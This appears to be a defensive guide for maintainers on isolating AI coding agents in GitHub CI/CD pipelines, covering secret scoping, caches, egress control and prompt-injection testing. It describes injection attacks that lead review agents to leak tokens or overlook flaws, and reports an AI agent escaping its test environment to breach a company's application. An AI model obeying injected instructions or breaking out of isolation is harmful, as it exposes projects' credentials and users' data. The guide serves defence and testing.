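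NSA and CISA's *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023) recommends requiring a second developer's approval before any developer can check in code. It also recommends separating duties, so that people who write code can't change the build environment and people who run builds can't change the code. NIST similarly bars developers from approving their own merges.

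The two-person rule is harder to interpret when an agent writes the code. If a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, two parties have handled the code but only one person has read it. To keep the rule's benefit, the project should count the developer who gave the task as the author and have somebody else approve the result.

The two US documents make recommendations on these points, and SLSA's requirements bind only those who claim to meet one of its levels. A project can therefore comply with all three and still have to decide where its agent may run.

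### When a script trusts the agent's output

The issue labeller from OpenAI's Codex repository already had two jobs, but the second trusted the first job's output. Most of the workflows that Wang and colleagues confirmed as exploitable passed data between steps, jobs or reusable workflows. When the researchers made TaintAWI ignore these transfers, it found only 89 of the 496 cases. An outsider's text could influence a write to GitHub in 391 cases and a shell command or another tool in 307.

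Ordinary scanners can easily miss this. GitHub's CodeQL found only 76 of the 496 cases, even after the researchers specified which inputs were prompts, because it did not track how a prompt influences the model's answer. The comparison favours TaintAWI because the 496 cases came from its own reports, but the gap is large enough that a clean CodeQL result should not reassure a maintainer.

The remedy is to define a valid result in advance and reject everything else. For the issue labeller, a valid result is a list of up to three known labels, which the script applies only to the issue that started the workflow. The script also passes the agent's text to other programs as data.

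A review comment has to be free text, so it can't be checked against a list of allowed values. The script can limit its length, remove links and post it only on the pull request under review. The comment may still be wrong or misleading.

Tests of the agent's patch should run in a separate job that has no secrets. If the write job ran them before opening a pull request, the agent's code would run in the same job as a token that can write to the repository.

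GitHub Agentic Workflows also has an optional output type that lets the agent start another workflow and supply its inputs. *Safe Outputs* gives the default limit as three such runs, while GitHub's FAQ gives it as one. Even one run is too many if the other workflow deploys the site, because the agent could then bypass the review. The maintainer should leave release workflows out of this option, and the deployment job should wait for approval no matter what started it.

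### Caches and folders that cross the boundary

Jobs on separate machines can still share a cache, which is how Khan's attack on Cline would have reached the release job. GitHub Agentic Workflows does not remove this risk by itself. GitHub's diagram shows the agent's job restoring a cache before the agent starts and saving one after it finishes. The cache is saved before the detection job has checked anything, and the checks on safe outputs do not apply to it.

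The build and deployment jobs should therefore never load a cache that the agent's job can write. The simplest way to guarantee this is to use no cache when building a release. If installing everything afresh adds two minutes and the project deploys 20 times a month, this adds 40 minutes of machine time a month, which is worthwhile to keep the agent's job from affecting a release through the cache.

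A shared folder causes the same problem. If the agent's job saves its whole workspace and the write job unpacks it, the write job may run a script or load a settings file that the agent has changed. The agent's job should pass on only the result file, and the write job should get its own scripts from the default branch.

### Agents that edit the pipeline

An agent that can propose code might propose a change to the workflow meant to restrict it. Review before merging may come too late, because the agent's pull request normally comes from a branch in the same repository. The rule that withholds secrets from forks then doesn't apply, and the altered workflow could run with the project's secrets before anyone has read it.

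According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, by default the pull requests an agent creates in GitHub Agentic Workflows do not start CI workflows, and the write job refuses any patch that changes a protected file. Protected files include everything under `.github/`, many files that list a project's dependencies, and the instruction files of the agent in use. A maintainer can have the write job open an issue instead of failing, so that a person decides what to do with the patch.

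Maintainers often want to test the agent's code automatically, and GitHub lets them add a token that starts CI on the agent's pull requests. The agent's tests and build scripts then run with whatever access the project gives its own developers' branches. To make this safe, the project should remove all secrets from the jobs that test pull requests.

The list of protected files also omits `Cargo.toml`, which lists a Rust project's dependencies, and ordinary scripts that the deployment workflow runs, such as `scripts/deploy.sh`. The instruction files it protects vary with the agent that writes the patch. If Copilot writes it, the list covers `AGENTS.md` but not `CLAUDE.md`, so in a project that uses Copilot for repairs and Claude for reviews, a hijacked Copilot could propose changes to Claude's instructions.

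It is safer to list the files the agent may change. For example, if a documentation agent is limited to `docs/**`, the write job refuses any patch that touches other files. The patch must also pass the protected list check. A project that writes its own version should also give the write job a token that cannot change workflow files.

According to GitHub's FAQ, the agent loads its instructions from the workflow's Markdown file at run time, so edits to them apply from the next run. Changes to the workflow's permissions or triggers take effect only after someone recompiles the file. A reviewer who reads only the compiled workflow would therefore miss new instructions to the agent.

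### Secrets inherited by reusable workflows

A workflow that calls a reusable workflow can either name the secrets to pass on or use `secrets: inherit`, which passes on every secret the calling workflow can use. Maintainers choose `secrets: inherit` because it is shorter and keeps working when they add a new secret.

Suppose the website project calls a shared review workflow this way. The review needs only the model key, but the workflow also receives the deployment key. If the owner of the shared workflow later adds a step that refers to the deployment key, the key reaches the agent's runner without any change to the website repository. Someone who reads only the website's workflow file won't see the key's name.

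The remedy is to pass each secret by name and pin the reusable workflow to an exact version. If the owner has to store a deployment credential, it belongs in the `production` environment rather than in a repository-wide secret, so that only a job that names the environment can get it. GitHub's planned scoped secrets may make this easier, but a project can already separate its secrets this way.

### Approval by habit

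The layout relies on a person reading the agent's code, and people read less carefully when they have too much to approve. If an agent runs 300 times a month and opens one pull request each time, the maintainers receive ten a day. NIST warns that false alarms from code analysis tools can similarly tire developers until they stop paying attention.

Large patches are harder to review. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* gives a default limit of 100 files per pull request, far more than most reviewers will read closely. A project could lower the limit to ten files and have the agent open pull requests only on request. GitHub opens the agent's pull requests as drafts by default, and the agent cannot override this, so a person must mark each one as ready before merging it.

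Approval requests should also be rare enough that reviewers can consider each one carefully. Fixed rules can handle labels and comments, so people can focus on code changes and deployments. An AI review should not count toward the required number of approvals, because the same text may mislead both the agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it.

Approving a deployment is different from reviewing code. On GitHub, the approver decides whether a job may proceed, and a busy person may approve it because the tests passed. The approval request should link to a list of everything merged since the last deployment, and someone other than the person who started the deployment should approve it. If new commits arrive after a reviewer approves a pull request, the project should require a fresh approval.

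### The invented example, rebuilt

In the invented project, the agent ran 300 times a month for 8 minutes each time, so the deployment key was exposed to it for 40 hours a month. Suppose the old job's environment also contained the model key and a job token with write access.

The owner now splits the work as described above, and the agent runs as often and as long as before. A 1-minute write job follows each run, and a separate 3-minute job runs for each of the project's 20 deployments a month. The deployment credential is therefore present for 20 × 3 = 60 minutes a month.

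| Credential | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment credential | Stored key in the agent's job, 40 hours a month | Temporary credential in the deployment job, 1 hour a month |
| Writable job token | Agent's job, 40 hours | Write job, 5 hours |
| Read-only job token | Not used | Agent's job, 40 hours |
| Model key | Agent's environment, 40 hours | Broker on the agent's runner, 40 hours |
| Permission to request a production identity | Not used | Deployment job only |

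The deployment credential is present for one-fortieth as long as before, but the risk hasn't necessarily fallen by the same factor. The more important change is that no agent runs during the hour when the credential is still present. A stranger's pull request can still mislead the agent, but the agent's runner no longer has a deployment credential to steal.

If the hosting company accepts only a fixed key, splitting the jobs gives a thief far fewer chances to steal it but does not by itself shorten how long a stolen copy works.

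With the new layout, the inventory also has to include the write job's script, the settings of the `production` environment and the trust rule for issuing the temporary credential. Anyone who can change these can undo the separation, so the project should require a second person's approval for such changes.

### Malicious code that passes review

An attacker who can't steal the deployment credential may still get the project to use it for them. A hijacked agent could write a patch that fixes a bug but also adds a few lines that send visitors' login details to an outside server. If the reviewer misses those lines, the build job includes them and the deployment job publishes them with the genuine credential. In the case Microsoft found, carelessly merging the pull request to a documentation site would have been enough to have this effect.

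A compromised dependency can put malicious code on the site without that code appearing in any patch. Its installation script runs in the build job, where it can alter the finished site. The deployment job will then confirm that the files came from the build job and upload them. Keeping the credential out of the build job stops the script from stealing it, but not from changing what the project publishes.

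Fixed rules cannot reliably recognise a backdoor and automated scanners miss some, so NSA and CISA recommend manual review. The damage from a missed backdoor depends on what the project publishes. A website owner can restore the previous version within minutes, though some visitors may already have had their login details stolen. Malicious code in a released package stays on every machine that installed the package until someone removes it.

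## Reducing exposure, testing the separation and responding to a leak

Moving the deployment credential into its own job takes time because someone has to rewrite the workflow, set up the `production` environment and change the trust rules. Until that is done, the agent keeps reading strangers' pull requests in a job that can access the deployment credential. After the move, the agent's job still has a job token and a way to call its model.

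### Defences for a job that still holds secrets

Isbarov and colleagues measured how much protection a maintainer can gain by changing the agent's workflow while leaving its secrets in place. They used the nine GitInject attacks delivered by pull request. Four steal a credential, four make the reviewer overlook a flaw, and one increases the project's model bill. They ran each attack five times under each defence, and did the same with five ordinary review tasks to see how much the defence interfered with normal reviews.

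| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Checkout does not save the job token | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restricted tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| These three together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Author filter alone | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| All four together | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Agent may advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |

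Stopping the checkout step from saving the job token takes one line and had no downside in these tests. It blocked three of the four thefts because those attacks relied on the saved token. The fourth could still take Gemini's model key from the harness process's environment, which the checkout setting doesn't affect. Isbarov and colleagues recommend the change for every repository, even those that don't use an agent.

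Restricting the agent's tools blocked all four thefts, since each one needed a shell command. The restriction has to cover commands that look harmless, such as `cat` and `grep`, because an attacker can steal a credential just by reading a file. It also has to cover tools outside the shell. In the case described earlier, Microsoft got the model key through Claude Code's file-reading tool while the shell was in a sandbox. An agent that can't run a malicious file may still be able to write one that a later step runs.

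Removing Markdown files blocked the six attacks that used `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or `GEMINI.md`, but not the three that used the pull request's description. It also made the agent fail one ordinary task, presumably the one that asked it to spot outdated documentation. Running the agent only when source code changes doesn't give the same protection, because a stranger can edit a source file and `CLAUDE.md` in the same pull request. It may be better to replace the stranger's instruction files with the copies from the default branch, so that the agent keeps the owner's conventions. The researchers did not test this, and as with removal, the maintainer has to know every path from which the harness loads instructions.

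Two attacks still worked with all three defences in place. One used a description to persuade the reviewer to ignore a flaw, and the other used the very long description to make the agent do resource-intensive work. Neither attack needs a shell, a saved token or an instruction file.

The author filter starts the agent only for contributors on a trusted list. It stopped every attack in the test, so adding the other three defences blocked nothing more, and it left one more ordinary task uncompleted. Every attack came from an outsider, so the test didn't measure what the other defences add when an attack gets past the filter. That could happen if a malicious instruction file is already on the default branch, or if someone has stolen a trusted contributor's account.

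The zero result also covers only nine known attacks. All nine worked against the undefended workflows, but the researchers apparently did not rewrite them to get around each defence, as a real attacker would. They left out their two issue-based attacks because none of these settings covers workflows triggered by issues.

With the filter, the website project loses automatic review of strangers' changes, which was its reason for having the agent. That is still reasonable while the deployment key is in the job, since the maintainers can review those changes themselves for a few weeks. Once the key has moved, the worst thing an attacker could steal may be a model key with a spending limit, so the project can reasonably drop the filter and keep the other three.

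### Narrowing the job token and the model key

Removing the agent's permission to merge blocked none of the nine attacks, but the test recorded only whether a theft or a misleading review happened. It did not measure what a thief could do with the token afterwards, which depends on the token's permissions.

A maintainer should set the token's permissions for each job, starting with read access to the code. When a workflow file lists any permissions, GitHub withholds the rest, so a missing permission shows up as a failed call in a test run. If the agent still posts its own comments, its token also needs permission to do so. The token should not have `actions: write`, which would let someone who steals it start other workflows.

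The model key needs its own limits, because only the author filter stopped the attack that runs up the owner's bill. GitHub accepts pull request descriptions of up to 65,536 characters, or about 22,100 tokens (the units providers bill by). The harness resends the whole conversation at every step, so the owner pays for that text several times. Isbarov and colleagues project that 100 such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111 and use 400 minutes of runner time. A workflow can't lower GitHub's limit, but it can run a script that stops the job before it calls the model if the description is too long. Some large but legitimate contributions will then need a human reviewer.

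The researchers also describe an attack they did not test. A stranger could keep submitting material that the model provider forbids until the provider suspends the project's key. Reviews would then stop, and the maintainers might mistake the failed runs for a temporary fault. Giving each repository its own key would confine the damage to one project.

### What egress control stops

Egress control limits the outside addresses a runner may contact. It blocks the simplest kind of theft, in which code on the runner sends a key straight to an attacker's server. That code can come from a malicious package, so egress control is also useful in jobs that have no agent.

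Restricting outbound network access can't stop a leak through an address that the job needs. The sandbox in one GitInject workflow blocked an attempt to send data to an outside server, but other attacks in the study published the job token in a GitHub comment. Network filtering can't distinguish that comment from a legitimate review.

Filtering requests by their contents can narrow the permitted channels a little. The npm registry, for instance, accepts uploads at the same address as downloads, so a rule that permits only downloads would stop an agent from publishing a stolen file there. Such a rule would not block Meged's route through Hugging Face, described earlier, because that route used only downloads.

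An agent with administrator rights may be able to switch off a filter that runs inside the runner. GitHub plans to put its own firewall outside the virtual machine, where such an agent can't change it. The design has a monitoring mode that records each outgoing request with the job, step and command that made it. An owner can monitor normal runs for a week or two, use the records to build a list of permitted addresses and then start blocking.

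The list can also change during a run. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) gives the example of a sandbox that can reach GitHub and npm while it installs packages and nothing afterwards. The website's review agent could work similarly, with only the route to its broker left open after installation. Installation scripts would still run while the network is open, so the job should receive no secrets until they finish.

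### What GitHub has released from its roadmap

In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub promised several controls that would make this work easier. The table gives GitHub's target period for starting each public preview, counted from March.

| Planned control | Purpose | Target for preview | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution rules | Restrict who and which events can start workflows | June to September | Available |
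| Workflow lockfiles | Tie each action to an exact version | June to September | Public preview |
| Scoped secrets | Tie each secret to a branch, environment or workflow | June to September | Release not confirmed |
| Actions Data Stream | Send records of runs to the owner's monitoring system | June to September | Release not confirmed |
| Egress firewall | Restrict the addresses that hosted runners may contact | September to December | Release not confirmed |

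The last three may already exist in a limited form, so an owner should check GitHub's current documentation before planning to use them. A December release of the firewall would still be on schedule.

Execution rules are the most useful of the released controls for a project that uses a coding agent. An organisation can use them to forbid `pull_request_target` in all its repositories, or to let only maintainers start a release manually. A trial mode lists the runs that a rule would have blocked, which helps an owner find the workflows that depend on the old behaviour.

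GitHub (2026) released lockfiles as a preview on 14 October, on its free and paid plans. A lockfile would have protected a project from the moved tags in the tj-actions attack if the maintainer had locked the action beforehand. A lockfile doesn't show whether the locked version is safe.

Scoped secrets would help most with the problem in this section. Under GitHub's plans, only a particular workflow could receive such a secret, and a modified workflow would not get it. This would make it harder for an attacker who adds a workflow to a repository, as in the Megalodon campaign, to collect the repository's keys. GitHub also plans to stop giving everyone with write access the power to manage secrets. Until these changes arrive, a protected environment is the closest substitute. Buildkite (2026) already has a similar feature that lets owners restrict a secret to one pipeline and narrow it further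 by branch or by the person who started the build.

On 20 October, GitHub (2026) put a package firewall into public preview for its Enterprise Cloud customers, separate from the planned egress firewall. It checks the packages that a runner or agent downloads and can hold back very new releases. It works only for package requests that an owner has set up to go through it, so it would not stop an agent from sending a key somewhere else.

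### Planting marker credentials

Once the separation is in place, a maintainer can test it with marker credentials, which are harmless, unique values that look like secrets. If each location has a different marker, the maintainer can tell where a leaked one came from.

| Where the maintainer plants a marker | Should the agent's job reach it? | What a leak would mean |
|---|---|---|
| `production` environment | No | The agent's job can enter the environment, or it shares a machine or folder with the deployment job |
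| Broker's environment | No | The boundary around the broker has failed |
| Home folder on the agent's runner | No, if the sandbox hides it | The sandbox exposes the folder |
| Old commit in the repository | Yes, if the job fetches the history | Any real secret in the history is exposed too |

In the most informative test, the maintainer replaces the agent with an ordinary script that has the same permissions, runs in the same container and looks for the markers in every place that the credential inventory lists. If the script can read a marker, a hijacked agent could too, even if today's model reliably refuses to. The script can also report directly what it found, whereas searching the agent's comments for a marker misses a copy that the agent has reversed or split up.

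The second test uses the real agent to show which markers it finds and publishes in practice, and whether the scanners detect them. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* describes a similar experiment by GitGuardian, which planted nine credentials in a simulated repository. In every run in which the agent investigated the repository, it found eight of them. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a general security assessment. One of the eight was a cloud key that the researchers had committed and then deleted in the next commit.

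A marker can also stay in place as an alarm, which security teams call a honeytoken. It has to be a working credential with no useful permissions, and its issuer reports any attempt to use it. According to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, Microsoft recommends honeytokens along with other decoys, and has seen them reduce attack traffic and detect intruders accurately. Honeytokens produce few false positives because no legitimate job has a reason to use them. They can't detect a thief who takes only the real key, so they don't replace monitoring of that key's use.

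### Live tests in a disposable repository

A maintainer should test prompt injection in a temporary copy of the repository, as GitInject does. The maintainer should replace the model key with a new one that has a low spending limit, and replace every other project secret with a marker. The copy should have the same organisation settings and kind of runner as the original. The attacks should come from a second account with no special access, because GitHub treats forks and outsiders differently.

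The maintainer can't test the production trust rule in the copy because jobs there have a different subject. They can test it by having the agent's job in the real repository attempt a harmless login to the production role and confirming that the login fails.

A script should decide whether an attack worked, for instance by checking through GitHub's API whether a marker has appeared in a comment. Isbarov and colleagues prefer this to an AI judge wherever possible because an injected instruction could mislead the judge too. The maintainer should also run ordinary tasks under the same settings, because somebody will probably switch off a defence that breaks normal reviews.

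A handful of clean runs is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If an attack fails in all *n* runs, its true success rate could be as high as 3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84), the upper end of a 95% interval. For five runs, this gives the 43.4% mentioned earlier. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 73 clean runs. A live run in GitInject typically took one to two minutes, so 73 runs would take about 1.2 to 2.4 hours. The result would apply only to one attack against one version of the model and harness.

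The test environment needs its own egress control. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that an AI agent escaped its isolated environment while a security researcher was evaluating ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing with AI agents. The agent broke into an internal sales application at the software company WorkOS, which was slow to notice the intrusion. The researcher deleted the customer data the agent had obtained.

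### Why simulated tests mislead

Simulators are a faster alternative to live tests. They give the agent pretend tools and check what it tries to do. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulator-based benchmarks with their own live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task, of which 14 had succeeded on real runners and 55 had failed.

| Benchmark | Working attacks judged safe | Failed attacks judged successful | Agreement with live results |
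|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

The missed attacks depended on things that exist only on a real runner. When an agent followed an instruction to read the saved Git credential, the simulated shell returned nothing, so the simulator recorded a failed attack. The real runner returned a working token. The false alarms occurred because AgentDojo, which has no sandbox that removes variables and no network restrictions, counted thefts that the real system would have blocked.

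InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live results more often than AgentDojo did, but overall accuracy means little here. Because 55 of the 69 attacks failed, a program that always answered "safe" would also score 79.7% in the agreement column.

Fourteen successful attacks is a small sample, and the 95% interval for AgentDojo's miss rate runs from 45% to 88%. The benchmarks were also not built for CI runners, and a simulator that reproduced a runner's files and variables might do much better. Maintainers can still use simulation to draft tests. GitInject itself can rebuild a workflow's prompt on a local machine and try an attack on the model in under five seconds. But maintainers need a live run to confirm the result, especially when the simulated attack fails.

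### Checking workflow files without running them

Static scanning examines the workflow files themselves. It is fast enough to run on every proposed change, and it can catch a mistake before a job ever receives a secret. As the CodeQL comparison showed, a general scanner may not follow text through a model's answer, so a project should add a few rules of its own. A check for the website project could reject a change if:

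- a job that runs an agent names the `production` environment or has the `id-token: write` permission;
- a workflow passes on its secrets with `secrets: inherit`;
- the build or deployment job loads a cache;
- a workflow that outsiders can start runs an agent without a check on the caller;
- an action has neither an exact version nor an entry in a lockfile.

If the project needs an exception, for example because an agent's broker uses federation to reach the model, a maintainer should record the reason next to the rule.

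The checking program has to come from the default branch, because otherwise a pull request could change both the workflow and the check. A static check can't inspect organisation settings, the contents of a self-hosted machine or the files that an installation script creates, so it can't replace the marker test.

### How little time a leak allows

On 5 November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* described attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, which programs use to sign in to an organisation's Microsoft cloud services under their own identities. Help Net Security reports that in one case an agent found a secret, signed in and began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's secret store, within five minutes of starting its search. When a batch of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of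 Microsoft's interface, the agent corrected the error and succeeded within about 28 seconds.

Help Net Security treats the five-minute case as an ARTEX attack, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. The timing is the same either way, though Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that five minutes describes one case, not an average. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that attackers using ARTEX in another campaign went from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours.

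The five minutes are also counted from the start of the search, not from the leak. A key in an obscure repository might go unnoticed for months, but an attacker who has just told a build agent to publish a key is already waiting for it. A project that leaks a key this way should therefore assume it has five minutes or less.

Since 9 November, GitHub (2026) has offered a preview feature that searches the logs of finished runs for secrets in known formats. If an agent prints a key in the first minute of an eight-minute job, the scan can't start until about seven minutes later. By then, an attacker who is watching the log and works as fast as the one Microsoft saw would already have the data. The alert still helps, because it tells the owner about a leak that might otherwise have stayed in the log until the next rotation.

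Defenders can sometimes detect an attacker from their behaviour. Help Net Security reports that, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, agentic attack tools "trade stealth for speed" and produce heavy traffic. However, a thief with a valid key logs in successfully, so an alarm that counts failed logins will not go off. For the website project, a better alarm would detect any use of the deployment credential outside a deployment job.

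The first steps of the response should run automatically, since a person may need five minutes to open the alert. An automatic response can cause an outage, and an outsider who can set off the alarm could cause one on purpose. That risk is acceptable for the deployment key, because revoking it leaves the live site running and only delays the next update. An owner should be more careful about automatically revoking a database password that the live site uses.

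### The order of the response

The first two steps limit the theft, the next three look for anything the attacker left behind, and the project issues a new credential only after those five.

1. **Stop the triggers.** Disable the affected workflows and cancel their running and queued jobs, so that no further job supplies a credential. Cancelling a job also ends the life of its job token. Save private copies of the logs before deleting anything that shows the secret.
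2. **Revoke the credential at its issuer.** Try the old value afterwards and confirm that the service rejects it. For a temporary cloud session, block the session in the cloud account and suspend the trust rule that allowed it.
3. **Find credentials derived from the stolen one.** Search the issuer's records from the earliest possible moment of theft for new keys, accounts, role assignments and trust rules. Check the repository for new branches, tags, workflow files and deploy keys.
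4. **Purge the caches.** Delete every cache that the affected job could write, along with any artifacts that later jobs use. Rebuild self-hosted machines from a clean image after keeping a copy for the investigation.
5. **Check published packages.** Compare every version in the registry with the project's own release records, and compare the contents with a clean build. Withdraw anything suspicious and tell users about it.
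6. **Reissue.** Create a new credential with fewer permissions, store it where the agent's job can't reach it, and repeat the marker test before turning the workflows back on.

A project that issues the new key first, to keep deployments running, may expose it to the attacker. If a poisoned cache remains, the next job will load the attacker's code in the same job as the new key. While its workflows are off, the website project can deploy an urgent change by hand from a clean machine.

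Help Net Security advises teams to find out which applications depend on a credential before rotating it, to avoid an outage. This is good advice for planned rotation, but there is no time for it during a theft, so the credential inventory should already list what revoking each key would break.

Deleting a secret from the repository doesn't replace revoking it, because the commit history still contains it. Many owners evidently never revoke their secrets. When GitGuardian retested secrets in January 2026 that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked.

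### Rotation that misses something

Cline revoked the wrong npm token, as described earlier. Trying the exposed one would have revealed the mistake within seconds.

Revoking the right credential can also fail if the thief has already used it to create another. Cybersecurity360 describes intrusions by a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940, in which ARTEX agents added new credentials to existing applications until one application gave itself the global administrator role. An owner who replaced only the first stolen secret would have left the intruders in control. Rotating every key also leaves in place the trust rules changed in the wfx-loot campaign.

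The search may have to extend beyond the project's own accounts. The link between the March 2026 Trivy compromise and the later LiteLLM compromise is a reason to warn other projects whose credentials a runner held. The Cline case is firmer evidence of incomplete credential rotation, which the link alone doesn't establish for Trivy.

If the logs don't go back far enough to show when the theft began, it is safest to assume that it began when the agent's job first had access to the credential. For the website project, that is the day someone added the deployment key to the review workflow, so the owner has to check every deployment and every change to the hosting account since then.
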